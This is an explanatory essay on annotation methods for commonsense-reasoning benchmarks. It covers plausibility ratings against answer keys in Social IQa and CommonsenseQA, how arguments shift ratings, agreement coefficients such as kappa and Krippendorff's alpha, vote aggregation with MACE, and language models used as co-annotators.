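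In 2024, a new group of 30 people scored 0.06 on the 46 test questions, where lower is better. GPT-4 scored 0.66, and a GPT-2 model trained on ProtoQA's game-show questions scored 0.61. On the other 55 questions, GPT-4 did better than the GPT-2 model, 0.67 to 0.80, so the set is too small to rank models with similar scores. People did much better than both models, but they were scored as a group. One person who always answers "shower" would score badly despite having perfectly good common sense. Matching the spread of answers is a sensible goal for a model that has to anticipate many different people, but it is questionable for one that has to give a single person a sensible answer.

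### Wording the question

Asking whether an answer is possible is different from asking whether it is plausible or likely, and annotators answer the question as it is worded. For example, it is possible that Dana unpacks her suitcase in the street, but not plausible. If someone tosses a coin, heads is plausible, but no more likely than tails.

Reading experiments show that people distinguish between what is possible and what is plausible. *Dissociating predictability, plausibility and possibility of sentence continuations in reading* collected separate ratings of German sentences. Every condition with anomalous continuations averaged 1.5 or less out of 5 for plausibility. The possible and impossible anomalous continuations differed far more clearly in rated possibility (t = 13.6, where a larger t means a clearer difference) than in rated plausibility (t = 3.9). People asked whether an answer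 is "possible" will therefore accept many answers that they would call implausible.

Asking whether an answer is "likely" also causes a problem when only one of several answers can come true, because at most one of them can have a probability above one half. An annotator who takes "likely" to mean "more likely than not" can't accept both the passer-by and the café as Dana's next step. The problem doesn't arise for Ash's feelings, since a person can be relieved and proud at once. MC-TACO's workers evidently took "likely" loosely, because all four accepted both "30 minutes" and "1 hour" for the same speech. To collect several good answers, a project should ask about plausibility or define "likely".

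Examples help workers understand a rating question more than definitions do. *Context-based facilitation of semantic access follows both logarithmic and linear functions* asked workers to rate how expected a sentence ending was and, separately, how plausible it was, and used examples to show the difference. Each list also mixed more and less plausible endings to encourage workers to use the whole scale. Such a mix matters for benchmarks because a worker who sees ten sensible answers in a row may start giving low ratings to the weakest of them.

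The form should also say when and for whom the answer has to hold. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a statement was true "during or shortly after" the event, because almost anything is plausible in some imaginary world. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) told annotators to go by typical human judgement rather than theoretical possibility, and by what an average adult knows without special training. For each option, it asked whether annotators believed it themselves and whether it counts as common sense, and they could answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". Asking both questions shows when an annotator's own belief differs from what they consider common sense.

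In that project, however, annotators saw each option already labelled correct or incorrect and judged whether the label was reasonable. People tend to go along with a label that looks sensible, so this probably overstates their agreement. *Arguments that Alter Minds* found that arguments written by a language model also sway people's plausibility ratings. Raters should see only the stem and the candidate answer, without anyone else's opinion of it.

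Finally, the form needs a way to reject the question. Workers in the study by Zhang and colleagues marked about 25% of the statements as not making sense. Without that box, many of these would have ended up as "impossible", alongside the carbonated ocean, and a model would have earned credit for spotting broken grammar. Uncertainty also needs its own box, because "not sure" describes the annotator and doesn't belong between "bad fit" and "good fit". For the café answer, the form could read:

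> Dana is walking to a friend's new flat for the first time when her phone battery dies. Proposed answer: she finds a café and charges her phone. Going only by this text and what most adults know, how plausible is this as the next thing she does? 5: almost anyone might do this; 4: many people might; 3: some people might; 2: it could happen, but it would be strange; 1: it could not happen. Or tick one: "The situation or the answer does not make sense." "I cannot judge this."

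The labels refer to numbers of people because "many people might" depends less on each rater's own threshold than "plausible" does. They include "might" so that raters can give the café a high rating without having to give the passer-by a low one.

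## Where plausibility ratings and answer keys disagree

Researchers can also use ratings to check a finished benchmark, because the answer people rate most plausible should match the answer key. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024) tried this on 250 items, half from Social IQa and half from CommonsenseQA. Five people rated each answer separately on the five-point plausibility scale, for a total of 5,000 ratings, and nobody rated two answers to the same question. In a separate task, five to ten people saw each whole item and voted for the best answer.

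In 28 of the 125 items from each benchmark (22.4%), the answer with the highest mean rating was not the key. One example is the item about Ash's retaken test. Its key is "accomplished", according to a poster by Palta and colleagues, but that answer got the lowest rating of the three options. Yet the majority vote matched the key in more than 87% of items in both benchmarks.

### Why the votes support the key more often

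The new vote largely repeats the procedure that produced the keys. For these Social IQa items, the key came from a majority vote of five people, and for CommonsenseQA, a checker had approved the question writer's choice. A new vote therefore tests whether another group would choose the same answer from the same list, and the group usually does. Plausibility ratings instead test whether the key is a good answer by itself and whether another option is just as good.

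Many of the votes were also close. After the first five votes per item, 28 items in each benchmark had no answer that led by at least two votes, so Palta and colleagues collected five more votes for each of those items. The same number of items were flagged based on the ratings, though not necessarily the same ones.

We can use the published percentages to calculate how often the two methods agreed. The percentages are consistent with 115 items per benchmark, probably because ten from each served as worked examples for the language models. The half items in the resulting counts probably represent tied votes.

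| | Social IQa | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and vote both support the key | 84 | 81.5 |
| Only the vote supports the key | 18.5 | 19 |
| Only the ratings support the key | 5 | 6.5 |
| Neither supports the key | 7.5 | 8 |

The items most likely to have wrong keys are in the last row, which holds about 7% of the items. The second row is more than twice as large, and in most of its items both the key and another option are probably defensible, so 22.4% is not the share of wrong keys.

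### What was wrong with the items

Palta and colleagues call an item "plausibly problematic" if its top-rated answer differs from the answer key. They read all 56 such items and sorted them by fault, sometimes giving one item several labels. The two most common faults were ambiguity and a mismatch between the question and at least one option.

To answer an ambiguous item, a reader has to assume something the stem leaves out. In one such item, Robin finds Aubrey in a mess and changes her into clean clothes, and the question is how you would describe Robin. "A kind caretaker" is the natural answer if Aubrey is a small child, and "a reliable friend" if the two are friends. Either would be a sound key if the stem gave Aubrey's age to match.

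A mismatch means an option can't answer the question as worded. In one Social IQa item, Riley looks at Jesse's new haircut and the question asks what will happen to Jesse. The options are to compliment Jesse on his hair, to go for a haircut and to see the haircut. None of these is something that happens to Jesse, and the first is what Riley might do. Social IQa uses templates to attach questions to events and borrows some distractors from other questions, which can easily produce such mismatches.

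Less often, the question itself was incoherent. One CommonsenseQA item asks what a flower's "neighbor" did when the flower grew tall to compete for sunlight, but doesn't identify the neighbor. Many readers would assume it is another plant, so these labels are partly a matter of opinion. Other items had no good answer. In one, Skylar goes back to check whether the stove is off, and the question is what Skylar needed to do before this. The choices are "anxious", "good" and having turned on the toaster.

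For comparison, Palta and colleagues read 28 randomly chosen items from each benchmark that the ratings had not flagged, and found no prominent issue in the vast majority. So disagreement between the ratings and the key helps to find faulty items. However, they don't report hiding the flags from the readers, and people look harder for faults where they expect them. A blind second reading of the same 112 items would be an easy way to check for this bias.

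The flag also misses some faulty items because it checks only which answer was rated highest. If the key averages 1.6 and the other options 1.2, the item passes, although every option is bad. It also passes if the key leads an equally sensible answer by 0.2. A better screen would require a minimum rating for the key, say 3, and a minimum lead over the highest-rated distractor, say half a point. Across the sample, the key averaged 3.86 on Social IQa and 4.23 on CommonsenseQA, and the top-rated answer led the runner-up by an average of 1.1 points on both, so most sound items should pass.

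### Five raters, ties and near-ties

Five ratings give a rough average. Suppose that the better of two answers has a true lead of $d$ points, that single ratings vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that $n$ different people rate each answer. The chance that the worse answer gets the higher mean is then about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and five raters per answer, this probability is 21% for a lead of half a point and 6% for a lead of one point. With twenty raters per answer, it would also be 6% for a lead of half a point. In CommonsenseQA the key has four rivals, and any of them may get a higher average rating by chance.

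Differences in raters' strictness cancel out in a vote, but they add noise to these ratings because different people rate different answers. Such differences can be large. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One rater gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. When people compared pairs instead, their rankings agreed better with one another.

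On the flagged items, the key's rating was usually close to that of the top-rated answer. Averaged over all items, the top-rated answer scored 0.12 points higher than the key on Social IQa and 0.10 higher on CommonsenseQA. The key is the top-rated answer on every unflagged item, so the whole difference comes from the flagged 22.4%, where the key must have scored about half a point lower on average. With only five raters, many of these flags would disappear if new people rated the answers, and some unflagged items would become flagged.

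The flags are still useful. Chance can easily reverse the order of two answers only when their ratings are close, and an item with two close answers is a poor forced-choice item whichever is rated higher. A flag is better evidence that the item has a strong competing answer than that its key is wrong.

The mean of five whole-number ratings is always a multiple of 0.2, so two answers will often tie for the highest rating. Whether these ties count as matches or mismatches with the answer key changes the reported rate of disagreement. Palta and colleagues don't describe how they handled ties. It would be safest to report them separately and collect more ratings for those items.

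People tended to split their votes somewhat more when the two highest mean plausibility ratings were close. The gap between those ratings correlated with the top-rated answer's share of votes at 0.40 on Social IQa and 0.39 on CommonsenseQA. The forced-choice model given earlier predicts this pattern. With an error of half a point, a lead of 0.2 points wins 61% of votes and a lead of one point wins 92%. The correlations are modest partly because both measures are noisy and partly because a vote share can't rise above 100%, however large the gap. A small gap is a good reason to reread an item, but it doesn't reliably predict how people will vote on it.

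*A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) found a similar link for the quality of arguments. Seven people compared each pair of arguments, and the study left out pairs on which fewer than 70% of them agreed. With one of the two scoring methods, the higher-scoring argument always won the comparison when the scores differed by more than 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ratings are expensive to collect. Palta and colleagues spent $1,052 on ratings and votes for 250 items, or about $4.20 per item, whereas writing and checking a CommonsenseQA question cost $0.33. A project with little money could rate only the items in its test set, or only those on which the first few votes were split. Rating only the split items would miss those with no good answer if everyone picks the same bad one.

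### Whether the other options matter

Rating answers one at a time assumes that an answer's plausibility doesn't depend on the other options. Palta and colleagues defend this as a principle, with an exception for options such as "none of the above". It is reasonable as a claim about the world, since listing the suitcase as another option doesn't change how likely Dana is to ask a passer-by.

People's sense of how likely an outcome is, however, depends on how the remaining chances are divided among the alternatives. In *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, Windschitl and Wells (1998) described raffles in which you hold three tickets and other people hold seven. Your chance is 30% whether seven people hold one ticket each or one person holds all seven. People gave nearly the same numerical estimates in both cases, but they felt less certain of winning when one person held all seven. Windschitl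 and Wells suggest that people compare their own outcome mainly with its strongest rival.

In *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, Windschitl found in six experiments that adding implausible alternatives often made the main outcome seem more likely. The effect appeared in bets and verbal measures but not in numerical estimates. If it carries over to test items, listing the suitcase would make asking a passer-by look better than it does alone. This is a reason to have people rate each answer on its own, so that a weak distractor can't raise the key's score.

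Rating each option alone also loses information, because the other options can show what kind of answer is expected. CommonsenseQA's question about buying pork chops at a corner shop has "iowa" as its key and "town" as a distractor. Someone who sees "town" alone will probably rate it highly, but someone who sees both may prefer "iowa" because it is more specific, even though a specific answer can't be more probable than a general one that includes it. Choosing the best answer here is a different task from choosing the most plausible one, so the vote and the ratings can conflict even when raters are careful.

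Such reversals are well known in research on choice. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews evidence that people can prefer one option when they see both together and the other when they judge each alone. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored language models' responses singly and in pairs, and the two sets of scores were inconsistent for 58% of 500 comparisons. The study suggests that people attend to different qualities in the two settings. A long response has more such qualities to judge than a short commonsense answer, so the rate of inconsistency is probably lower for benchmark items.

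Nobody in the 2024 study rated the answers while seeing the full list, so its data can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the rating scale. Having a third group rate all of an item's options together would separate the two. If that group's top-rated answer matched the key much more often than 77.6% of the time, the list would explain much of the disagreement.

### Accuracy on the flagged items

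Palta and colleagues also gave the items to nine language models available in early 2024, including GPT-4 and several sizes of Llama 2, Mistral and Yi. The table shows how often each model's choice and the people's majority vote matched the key.

| | Social IQa, flagged | Social IQa, other | CommonsenseQA, flagged | CommonsenseQA, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7% | 87.6% | 66.7% | 85.2% |
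| Mixtral | 53.8% | 86.5% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Yi 9B | 73.1% | 91.0% | 74.1% | 85.2% |
| Yi 34B | 61.5% | 94.4% | 70.4% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 59.3% | 92.0% |
| Average of nine models | 53.8% | 84.1% | 63.4% | 82.8% |
| People | 71.2% | 94.4% | 70.4% | 92.6% |

People and models all did worse on the flagged items. The models' average fell by more than people's on Social IQa (30 points against 23) but by less on CommonsenseQA (19 against 22), so Palta and colleagues' claim that the models lost more than people did holds only for Social IQa. The flagged groups contain only 26 and 27 items, so a single item changes a score by almost four points, and Yi 9B's lead over GPT-4 on these items means little.

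The flagged items can still change which model scores highest. On all CommonsenseQA items, Yi 34B beat GPT-4 by 86.1% to 84.3%. Without the flagged items, GPT-4 leads by 92.0% to 90.9%, a lead of one item.

Some flagged items may be sound but hard. Palta and colleagues take the low scores on flagged items as a sign of underlying faults rather than mere difficulty, but low scores alone can't show this, since a hard item with a correct key would also lower them. The scores also measure agreement with the disputed keys, so a model that picks the answer people rated highest is marked wrong on every flagged item.

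When the ratings and the key disagree, the ratings are usually better evidence of the right answer. A proof can show that most people are wrong about a hard mathematics problem, but a commonsense key usually rests on nothing beyond what people think. If educated adults read the stem and rate another answer higher, it is hard to say in what sense the key is right. However, raters may overlook a word, as happened with "someone's package" in Balanced COPA, or miss a social cue that they would accept once it was pointed out. The key should stand in these cases, because the item is hard in the ordinary sense.

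One way to find these exceptions is to show people the reasoning behind the key and see whether they change their minds, though bad reasoning may persuade them too.

### How far an argument can move a rating

In *Everything is Plausible* (2025), which appeared at a conference in 2026 as *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Rankel and colleagues measured how much arguments change plausibility ratings. They took the key and one random distractor from each of 100 of the earlier questions, 50 from each benchmark. For each of these 200 answers, they had the language model GPT-4o write one short argument that the answer was plausible and one that it was implausible. They instructed it to argue the assigned side "no matter what".

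People then rated each answer with the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each answer in each of these three conditions, giving 3,000 new ratings. The human ratings without arguments came from the earlier study. Seventeen language models rated every answer in all four conditions, giving another 13,600 ratings. The table gives people's mean ratings.

| | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
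|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa, key | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social IQa, distractor | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| CommonsenseQA, key | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA, distractor | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

An argument against the keyed answer lowered its rating by more than a point. In one item, Riley lays a blanket over their arms to keep warm. The question asks what Riley needed to do first, and the keyed answer is to get a blanket from the closet. GPT-4o argued that this was implausible because Riley already had the blanket. The argument is poor because the question asks about the time before Riley used the blanket, but the answer's mean rating still fell by 3.2 points.

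Even arguments for the key lowered its rating. The study's explanation is that people expect others to say only what needs saying, so an argument that something obvious is "plausible" makes them wonder whether it is merely plausible. Alternatively, the new raters, who took part later, may have avoided both ends of the scale. Greater strictness alone can't explain the results, because distractors gained almost half a point in the same condition. A group rating the answers without arguments at the same time would have ruled out such differences in how raters used the scale. Comparing ratings given after arguments for and against an answer avoids this problem, and those ratings differed by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

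For an answer key, the gap between the plausibility ratings of the keyed answer and the distractor matters more than how high the ratings are. Without arguments, raters scored the keyed answer 1.8 points above the distractor on Social IQa and 1.9 points above it on CommonsenseQA. Every kind of argument shrank this gap by between a quarter and a half, even when raters saw both sides. One-sided arguments could reverse the gap. On Social IQa, distractors with an argument in their favour averaged 2.81, slightly more than keyed answers with an argument against them.

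Models were at least as easy to sway as people. An argument for a distractor raised its rating by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as with people. An argument against a key lowered its rating by 1.7 points with OpenAI's models and by 1.1 to 1.2 with other companies' models. The study suggests that OpenAI's models may favour text by GPT-4o, which is also an OpenAI model. Anyone who uses a model to rate answers should therefore keep other models' explanations out of its prompt.

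The study also reports an "anchoring effect", in which answers with higher initial ratings gained less or fell further. Part of this is regression to the mean. If five raters happen to be generous, the next five will probably give a lower mean whatever argument they read. The result is therefore weak evidence that people cling to their first opinion, especially as different people gave the first and second ratings.

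Many projects ask writers to justify their answers, which helps researchers spot bad questions. But if checkers read the justification before they vote, their agreement with the key partly measures how persuasive the writer was. Justifications should stay hidden until the votes and ratings are in. A rater who first asks a chatbot for its answer is in much the same position as a checker who has read the justification, and the researchers won't know the rater did this.

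Arguments may be more useful afterwards, for repairing items. An argument often persuades people by adding a circumstance that the stem leaves open, such as that a dropped glass might land on a trampoline. If one such circumstance changes many ratings, the writer can rule it out in the stem and have new people rate the answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether this produces better items.

### Abstract words and invented explanations

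People can also readily supply such circumstances without an argument to prompt them, as Eichel and Schulte Im Walde's study of physical and abstract plausibility shows. The researchers took 1,080 simple events from Wikipedia, each made of a subject, a verb and an object, such as "law prohibits discrimination". They made another 1,080 by replacing two of the three words at random, which produced events such as "humour requires merger". Ten people rated each event on a slider from implausible to plausible, and had to move it off the middle.

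Removing unreliable raters and then events with fewer than eight remaining ratings left 1,733 events, with nine ratings each on average. The table shows how often at least 70% of an event's raters were on the same side.

| | Mostly "plausible" | Mostly "implausible" | No clear majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 862 events from Wikipedia | 72% | 1% | 27% |
| 871 scrambled events | 35% | 5% | 59% |

Raters clearly rejected only one scrambled event in twenty, and clearly accepted a third of them. Some scrambled events do make sense by accident, but raters were also more willing to call an event plausible when its words were abstract. The events they rejected tended to have more concrete subjects and objects. Eichel and Schulte Im Walde suggest that concrete words bring a fixed image to mind, so people notice at once that rain doesn't break a belly. Abstract words make it easier to imagine a situation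 in which the sentence is true.

The cleaning probably exaggerated the preference for "plausible". It removed people who rejected more than three quarters of the real events they saw, but not those who accepted nearly all the scrambled ones. It also removed people who agreed too little with the other raters, which made disagreement look smaller than it was. The researchers later dropped one of the hidden check questions, "water cuts ball", which was meant to be obviously implausible, because high-pressure water jets might be able to cut a ball.

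These sentences had no stem, and a stem would rule out many of the situations that people imagine. Still, the result fits the difference between the two benchmarks. Raters agreed less on Social IQa (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46) than on CommonsenseQA (0.64), and Palta and colleagues suspect that social situations are harder to judge. Many Social IQa options name feelings, and it is easy to think of a reason why Ash might feel relieved, accomplished or proud. A distractor about a physical action is easier to rule out, because a single concrete fact in the stem, such as Dana's dead battery, can make it impossible.

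## Checking agreement and turning several votes into one label

Some people will accept the answer about Dana's café and others will reject it, however researchers word the question. A benchmark has to store one label, so its makers need a rule for combining votes. They also need to know whether the votes are consistent enough to be worth combining.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of candidates to which two annotators give the same label. Annotators who don't read the question will still agree on about half the candidates if they use two labels equally often, and on more if they use one label much more than the other. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), give the example of a category that covers 95% of the items. Two annotators who guess in that proportion agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is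 worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this when the same two people label every candidate:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

$P_o$ is the raw agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Annotators 1 and 2 give label $c$ to shares $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ of the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

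Suppose Ana and Ben judge 100 candidates:

| | Ben: plausible | Ben: implausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: plausible | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Ana: implausible | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose two annotators each judge 100 candidates and agree on 90 of them. If each labels 90 candidates "plausible", chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If they had instead agreed on 45 plausible and 45 implausible candidates, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

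Statisticians call this drop the kappa paradox, but it makes sense for a benchmark. Of the 15 candidates that at least one of the two called implausible, they agreed on only five. This disagreement matters most because a distractor has to be implausible, and it doesn't show up in the 90% agreement.

Kappa becomes useless when nearly every label is the same. If Ana accepts everything and Ben accepts 98 of 100, they agree on 98%, but they would also agree on 98% by chance, so kappa is 0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas of 0.000 for this reason. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), kappa was −0.11 for one set of ratings, although the annotators gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point.

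*Move Fast and Mend Things* therefore adds another coefficient, Gwet's AC1. With two labels, it sets chance agreement at $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of one label. For Ana and Ben, chance agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.88. The same 100 judgements give 0.90, 0.44 or 0.88, depending on the measure. A project with two annotators and two labels can instead report the four counts, one for each combination of labels.

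A hundred candidates is also a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for Ana and Ben's kappa is wide, from roughly 0.15 to 0.75. James (2026) calls confidence intervals essential in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures.

### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Crowdsourcing projects rarely have the same two people label everything. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of votes on each candidate, but they can come from different people. If candidate $i$ has $n$ votes, of which $n_{ic}$ are for label $c$, the share of agreeing pairs is

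$$P_i = \frac{\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

With five votes, the fraction of vote pairs that agree is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.6 for a four-to-one split and 0.4 for a three-to-two split. The average of this fraction over all candidates replaces $P_o$. To get chance agreement, square each label's share of all the votes in the dataset and add the squares.

For example, Kejriwal and colleagues published vote counts for ComVE, the benchmark with "He drinks milk". The counts give an average pairwise agreement of 82% on its 2,000 sentences. Chance agreement is at least 50% with two labels, so Fleiss' kappa is at most 0.65.

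Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average difference between two labels for the same candidate, and $D_e$ is the average difference between any two labels in the dataset. For unordered labels, the difference is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For ratings, researchers often square the difference, so ratings of 4 and 5 differ by 1, while ratings of 1 and 5 differ by 16. Alpha also works when some candidates have more votes than others.

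| Measure | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two annotators, or the average over pairs; no correction for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two people label every candidate, with unordered labels |
| Fleiss' kappa | Every candidate has the same number of votes, possibly from different people, with unordered labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of annotators, missing votes, and either ratings or unordered labels |

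Despite their similar names, Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa estimate chance agreement differently. Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies, while Fleiss' kappa and alpha pool everyone's. Artstein and Poesio point out that Fleiss' kappa extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi. Alpha is also close to Scott's pi when two people use unordered labels, although James equates it with Cohen's kappa. The choice of measure makes almost no difference for Ana and Ben, because they use the labels equally often.

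Alpha depends on the mix of candidates. For example, five raters judged how plausible it is that Ash feels "relieved", "accomplished" or "proud" after retaking a test. With squared differences, $D_o$ is 2.80 and $D_e$ is 2.91 for these 15 ratings, so alpha is 0.04. Most of the ratings were 4 or 5, so the raters broadly agreed that all three feelings are plausible. But alpha measures how well the ratings separate the options, and these ratings barely do. If we add a fourth option that all five raters mark as impossible, alpha rises to 0.66, even though the ratings of the other three are unchanged.

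A dataset with silly distractors will therefore show better agreement than one with subtle distractors, even if the raters are equally careful, which makes fixed pass marks hard to justify. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is more lenient and calls kappas above 0.6 generally acceptable. Palta and colleagues found alphas of 0.46 and 0.64 for their plausibility ratings. Both are below 0.667, but the options may be as responsible for that as the raters.

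### Majority vote and shared mistakes

The usual way to combine votes is to take the label with the most. If five people vote independently and each is right 80% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} = 0.20 + 0.41 + 0.33 = 0.94$$

By this calculation, five mediocre voters together are as accurate as one rather good voter. But it assumes that each voter is equally likely to err on every item and that voters err independently. On commonsense items, people tend to err on the same items because they overlook the same word or make the same assumption.

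Suppose that voters are right 95% of the time on three quarters of the items and 35% of the time on the rest, where some detail misleads most readers. Their average accuracy is still 80%. A majority of five now gets nearly all the clear items right but only 24% of the misleading ones, for a total of 81%, one percentage point better than a single voter. With 25 voters the total falls to about 77%, because a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer on the misleading items.

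On a truly ambiguous item, there may be no mistake to correct. If 60% of people prefer the passer-by and 40% the café, two separate panels of five would choose the same answer by majority vote only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. A finished dataset that listed only the majority answer would not show this uncertainty.

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) note in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* that workers who want to finish quickly often tick the same option every time, usually the first. If several of them label the same item, they can outvote everyone who read it. Hovy and colleagues also found that going from an odd to an even number of voters doesn't help and sometimes hurts. A sixth vote can't overturn a three-to-two majority, but it can create a tie.

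### Margins and extra votes

Researchers can require more than a bare majority, such as at least four of five votes, before accepting a label. If voters are independent and each is right 80% of the time, 74% of the items get a correct label, fewer than 1% get a wrong one, and the remaining quarter get no label.

Collecting five more votes on the open items and then requiring a lead of two settles most of them. In the end, 96.8% of labels are right, 1.1% are wrong and 2.1% of items are tied, with an average of 6.3 votes per item. Collecting seven votes on every item would take more votes and leave 3.3% of labels wrong, so it is better to use the extra votes on close items.

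The rule works less well on the passer-by and the café. If the true split is 60 to 40, the procedure still gives the item a label 84% of the time, and nearly a quarter of those labels are the less popular answer. If the researchers kept collecting votes until one answer led by two, every item would eventually get a label, even at 50 to 50. A project needs a limit on extra votes and should record which items needed them, since a close first round is a reason to reread the stem.

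### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote gives a careful reader and a random clicker equal weight. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a program by Hovy and colleagues, uses only the votes to estimate how far to trust each person, without an answer key.

It assumes that each item has one true label. With probability $\theta_j$, annotator $j$ reads the item and gives that label. Otherwise the annotator guesses, choosing label $t$ with a personal probability $\xi_{jt}$ that has nothing to do with the item. The chance that annotator $j$ votes for $t$ is therefore

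$$\theta_j + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jt} \ \text{ if } t \text{ is true}, \qquad (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jt} \ \text{ if it is not}$$

The program then works in a loop:

1. Start with random values of $\theta$ and $\xi$ for every annotator.
2. Use them to calculate how probable each label is for each item.
3. Use those probabilities to estimate $\theta$ and $\xi$ again. Annotators whose votes match the probable labels gain trust, and the others lose it.
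4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 50 rounds. Do all of this 100 times from different starting values, and keep the result that best explains the votes.
5. Give each item its most probable label, or leave out the items with the least certain labels.

Suppose two annotators with a $\theta$ of 0.9 call an answer implausible, and three with a $\theta$ of 0.1 call it plausible. If all of them choose evenly between the labels when they guess, each vote from the first two multiplies the odds in favor of its label by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and each vote from the other three by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. The combined odds are about 200 to 1 for "implausible", even though the majority voted "plausible".

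In practice the gain is smaller. Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three sets of Mechanical Turk labels for which expert labels also existed. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, majority vote matched the experts on 90% of items and MACE on 93%. For the order of events, the figures were 93% and 94%, and for word meanings both methods reached 99%. Leaving out the least certain 10% of items raised MACE's agreement with the experts to 95% on the first task and 97% on the second.

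MACE's trust scores were better at identifying good annotators than each person's average Cohen's kappa with the others. The trust scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with people's real accuracy on all three sets, while the correlations for average kappa were 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. The last figure is so low because almost all the word-meaning items had the same few labels, the same problem that gave Ben and an all-accepting Ana a kappa of 0.

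MACE's assumption that each item has one true label fits commonsense judgements badly. It treats a villager who keeps rejecting the café as someone who guesses, and gives the villager's votes less weight on every other item too. MACE also can't detect a mistake that most annotators share. It gives more weight to the annotators who made the mistake and less to those who read the item properly.

### Removing annotators until they agree

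In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) combined several of these methods to build a test of how well models judge duration. Workers saw a tweet with a photo and a location and estimated how much longer its author would stay in that city before leaving. The options were up to 24 hours, 1 to 30 days, more than 30 days, and "cannot determine". About 2,500 people took part, and each tweet got five labels.

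Yu and colleagues threw out about 30% of the labels for failed checks or random clicking. They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each batch. If it was below 0.6, they used MACE to find the least competent worker, deleted all of that worker's labels and calculated alpha again. They repeated this until alpha reached 0.6. The final alpha averaged 0.68, and an average of 2.5 of the five labels per tweet remained.

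Hovy and colleagues warned in 2013 about deleting the person who agrees least with the others. Doing so always raises agreement, whether or not that person's labels were bad, and there is no natural stopping point. They designed MACE to weight people's votes so that nobody has to be deleted.

Selecting annotators by how well they agree can produce apparent agreement by chance. Suppose six people label 20 candidates by tossing coins. Any two of them will agree on 10 candidates on average, but the best of the 15 possible pairs will typically agree on about 14, for a kappa of around 0.4. Someone who kept only that pair would report fair agreement even though the labels were random.

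The 0.68 therefore doesn't measure how much people agree about these tweets. The procedure removed workers until alpha reached 0.6, so alpha was certain to end up at 0.6 or higher as long as enough workers remained. The score does show that the remaining labels are consistent with one another, which is useful to know if they will be used to train a model, but it doesn't predict how a new worker would answer. It would be more informative to report alpha before any removals, along with the number of workers removed. Researchers could also use half of the items to decide whom to remove and report alpha on the other half, or have new workers label a sample.

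### Language models as co-annotators

Yu and colleagues also had six language models label the tweets. They excluded any model whose kappa was below 0.2, which removed Qwen 2.5 (0.17) and GPT5-mini (0.19). They then used MACE to merge the labels from Grok 4 (0.30), Claude 3 Haiku (0.33), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.53) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.56). All four scored below the 0.6 that the study required of people, though the coefficients for models and people aren't strictly comparable.

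These kappas measure agreement between models, so the bar favors models that label like the others. The two models with the highest kappas come from the same family. The bar removed GPT5-mini and kept Claude 3 Haiku. When the researchers later tested models against the finished answer key, GPT5-mini was one of the better annotators, with an F1 between 0.62 and 0.71 depending on the prompt, while Claude 3 Haiku scored between 0.32 and 0.46.

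After the deletions, the workers agreed well among themselves, but their combined labels matched the models' combined labels on only 36% of tweets. That is below the 46% expected by chance, given the published percentages, and makes Cohen's kappa about −0.17.

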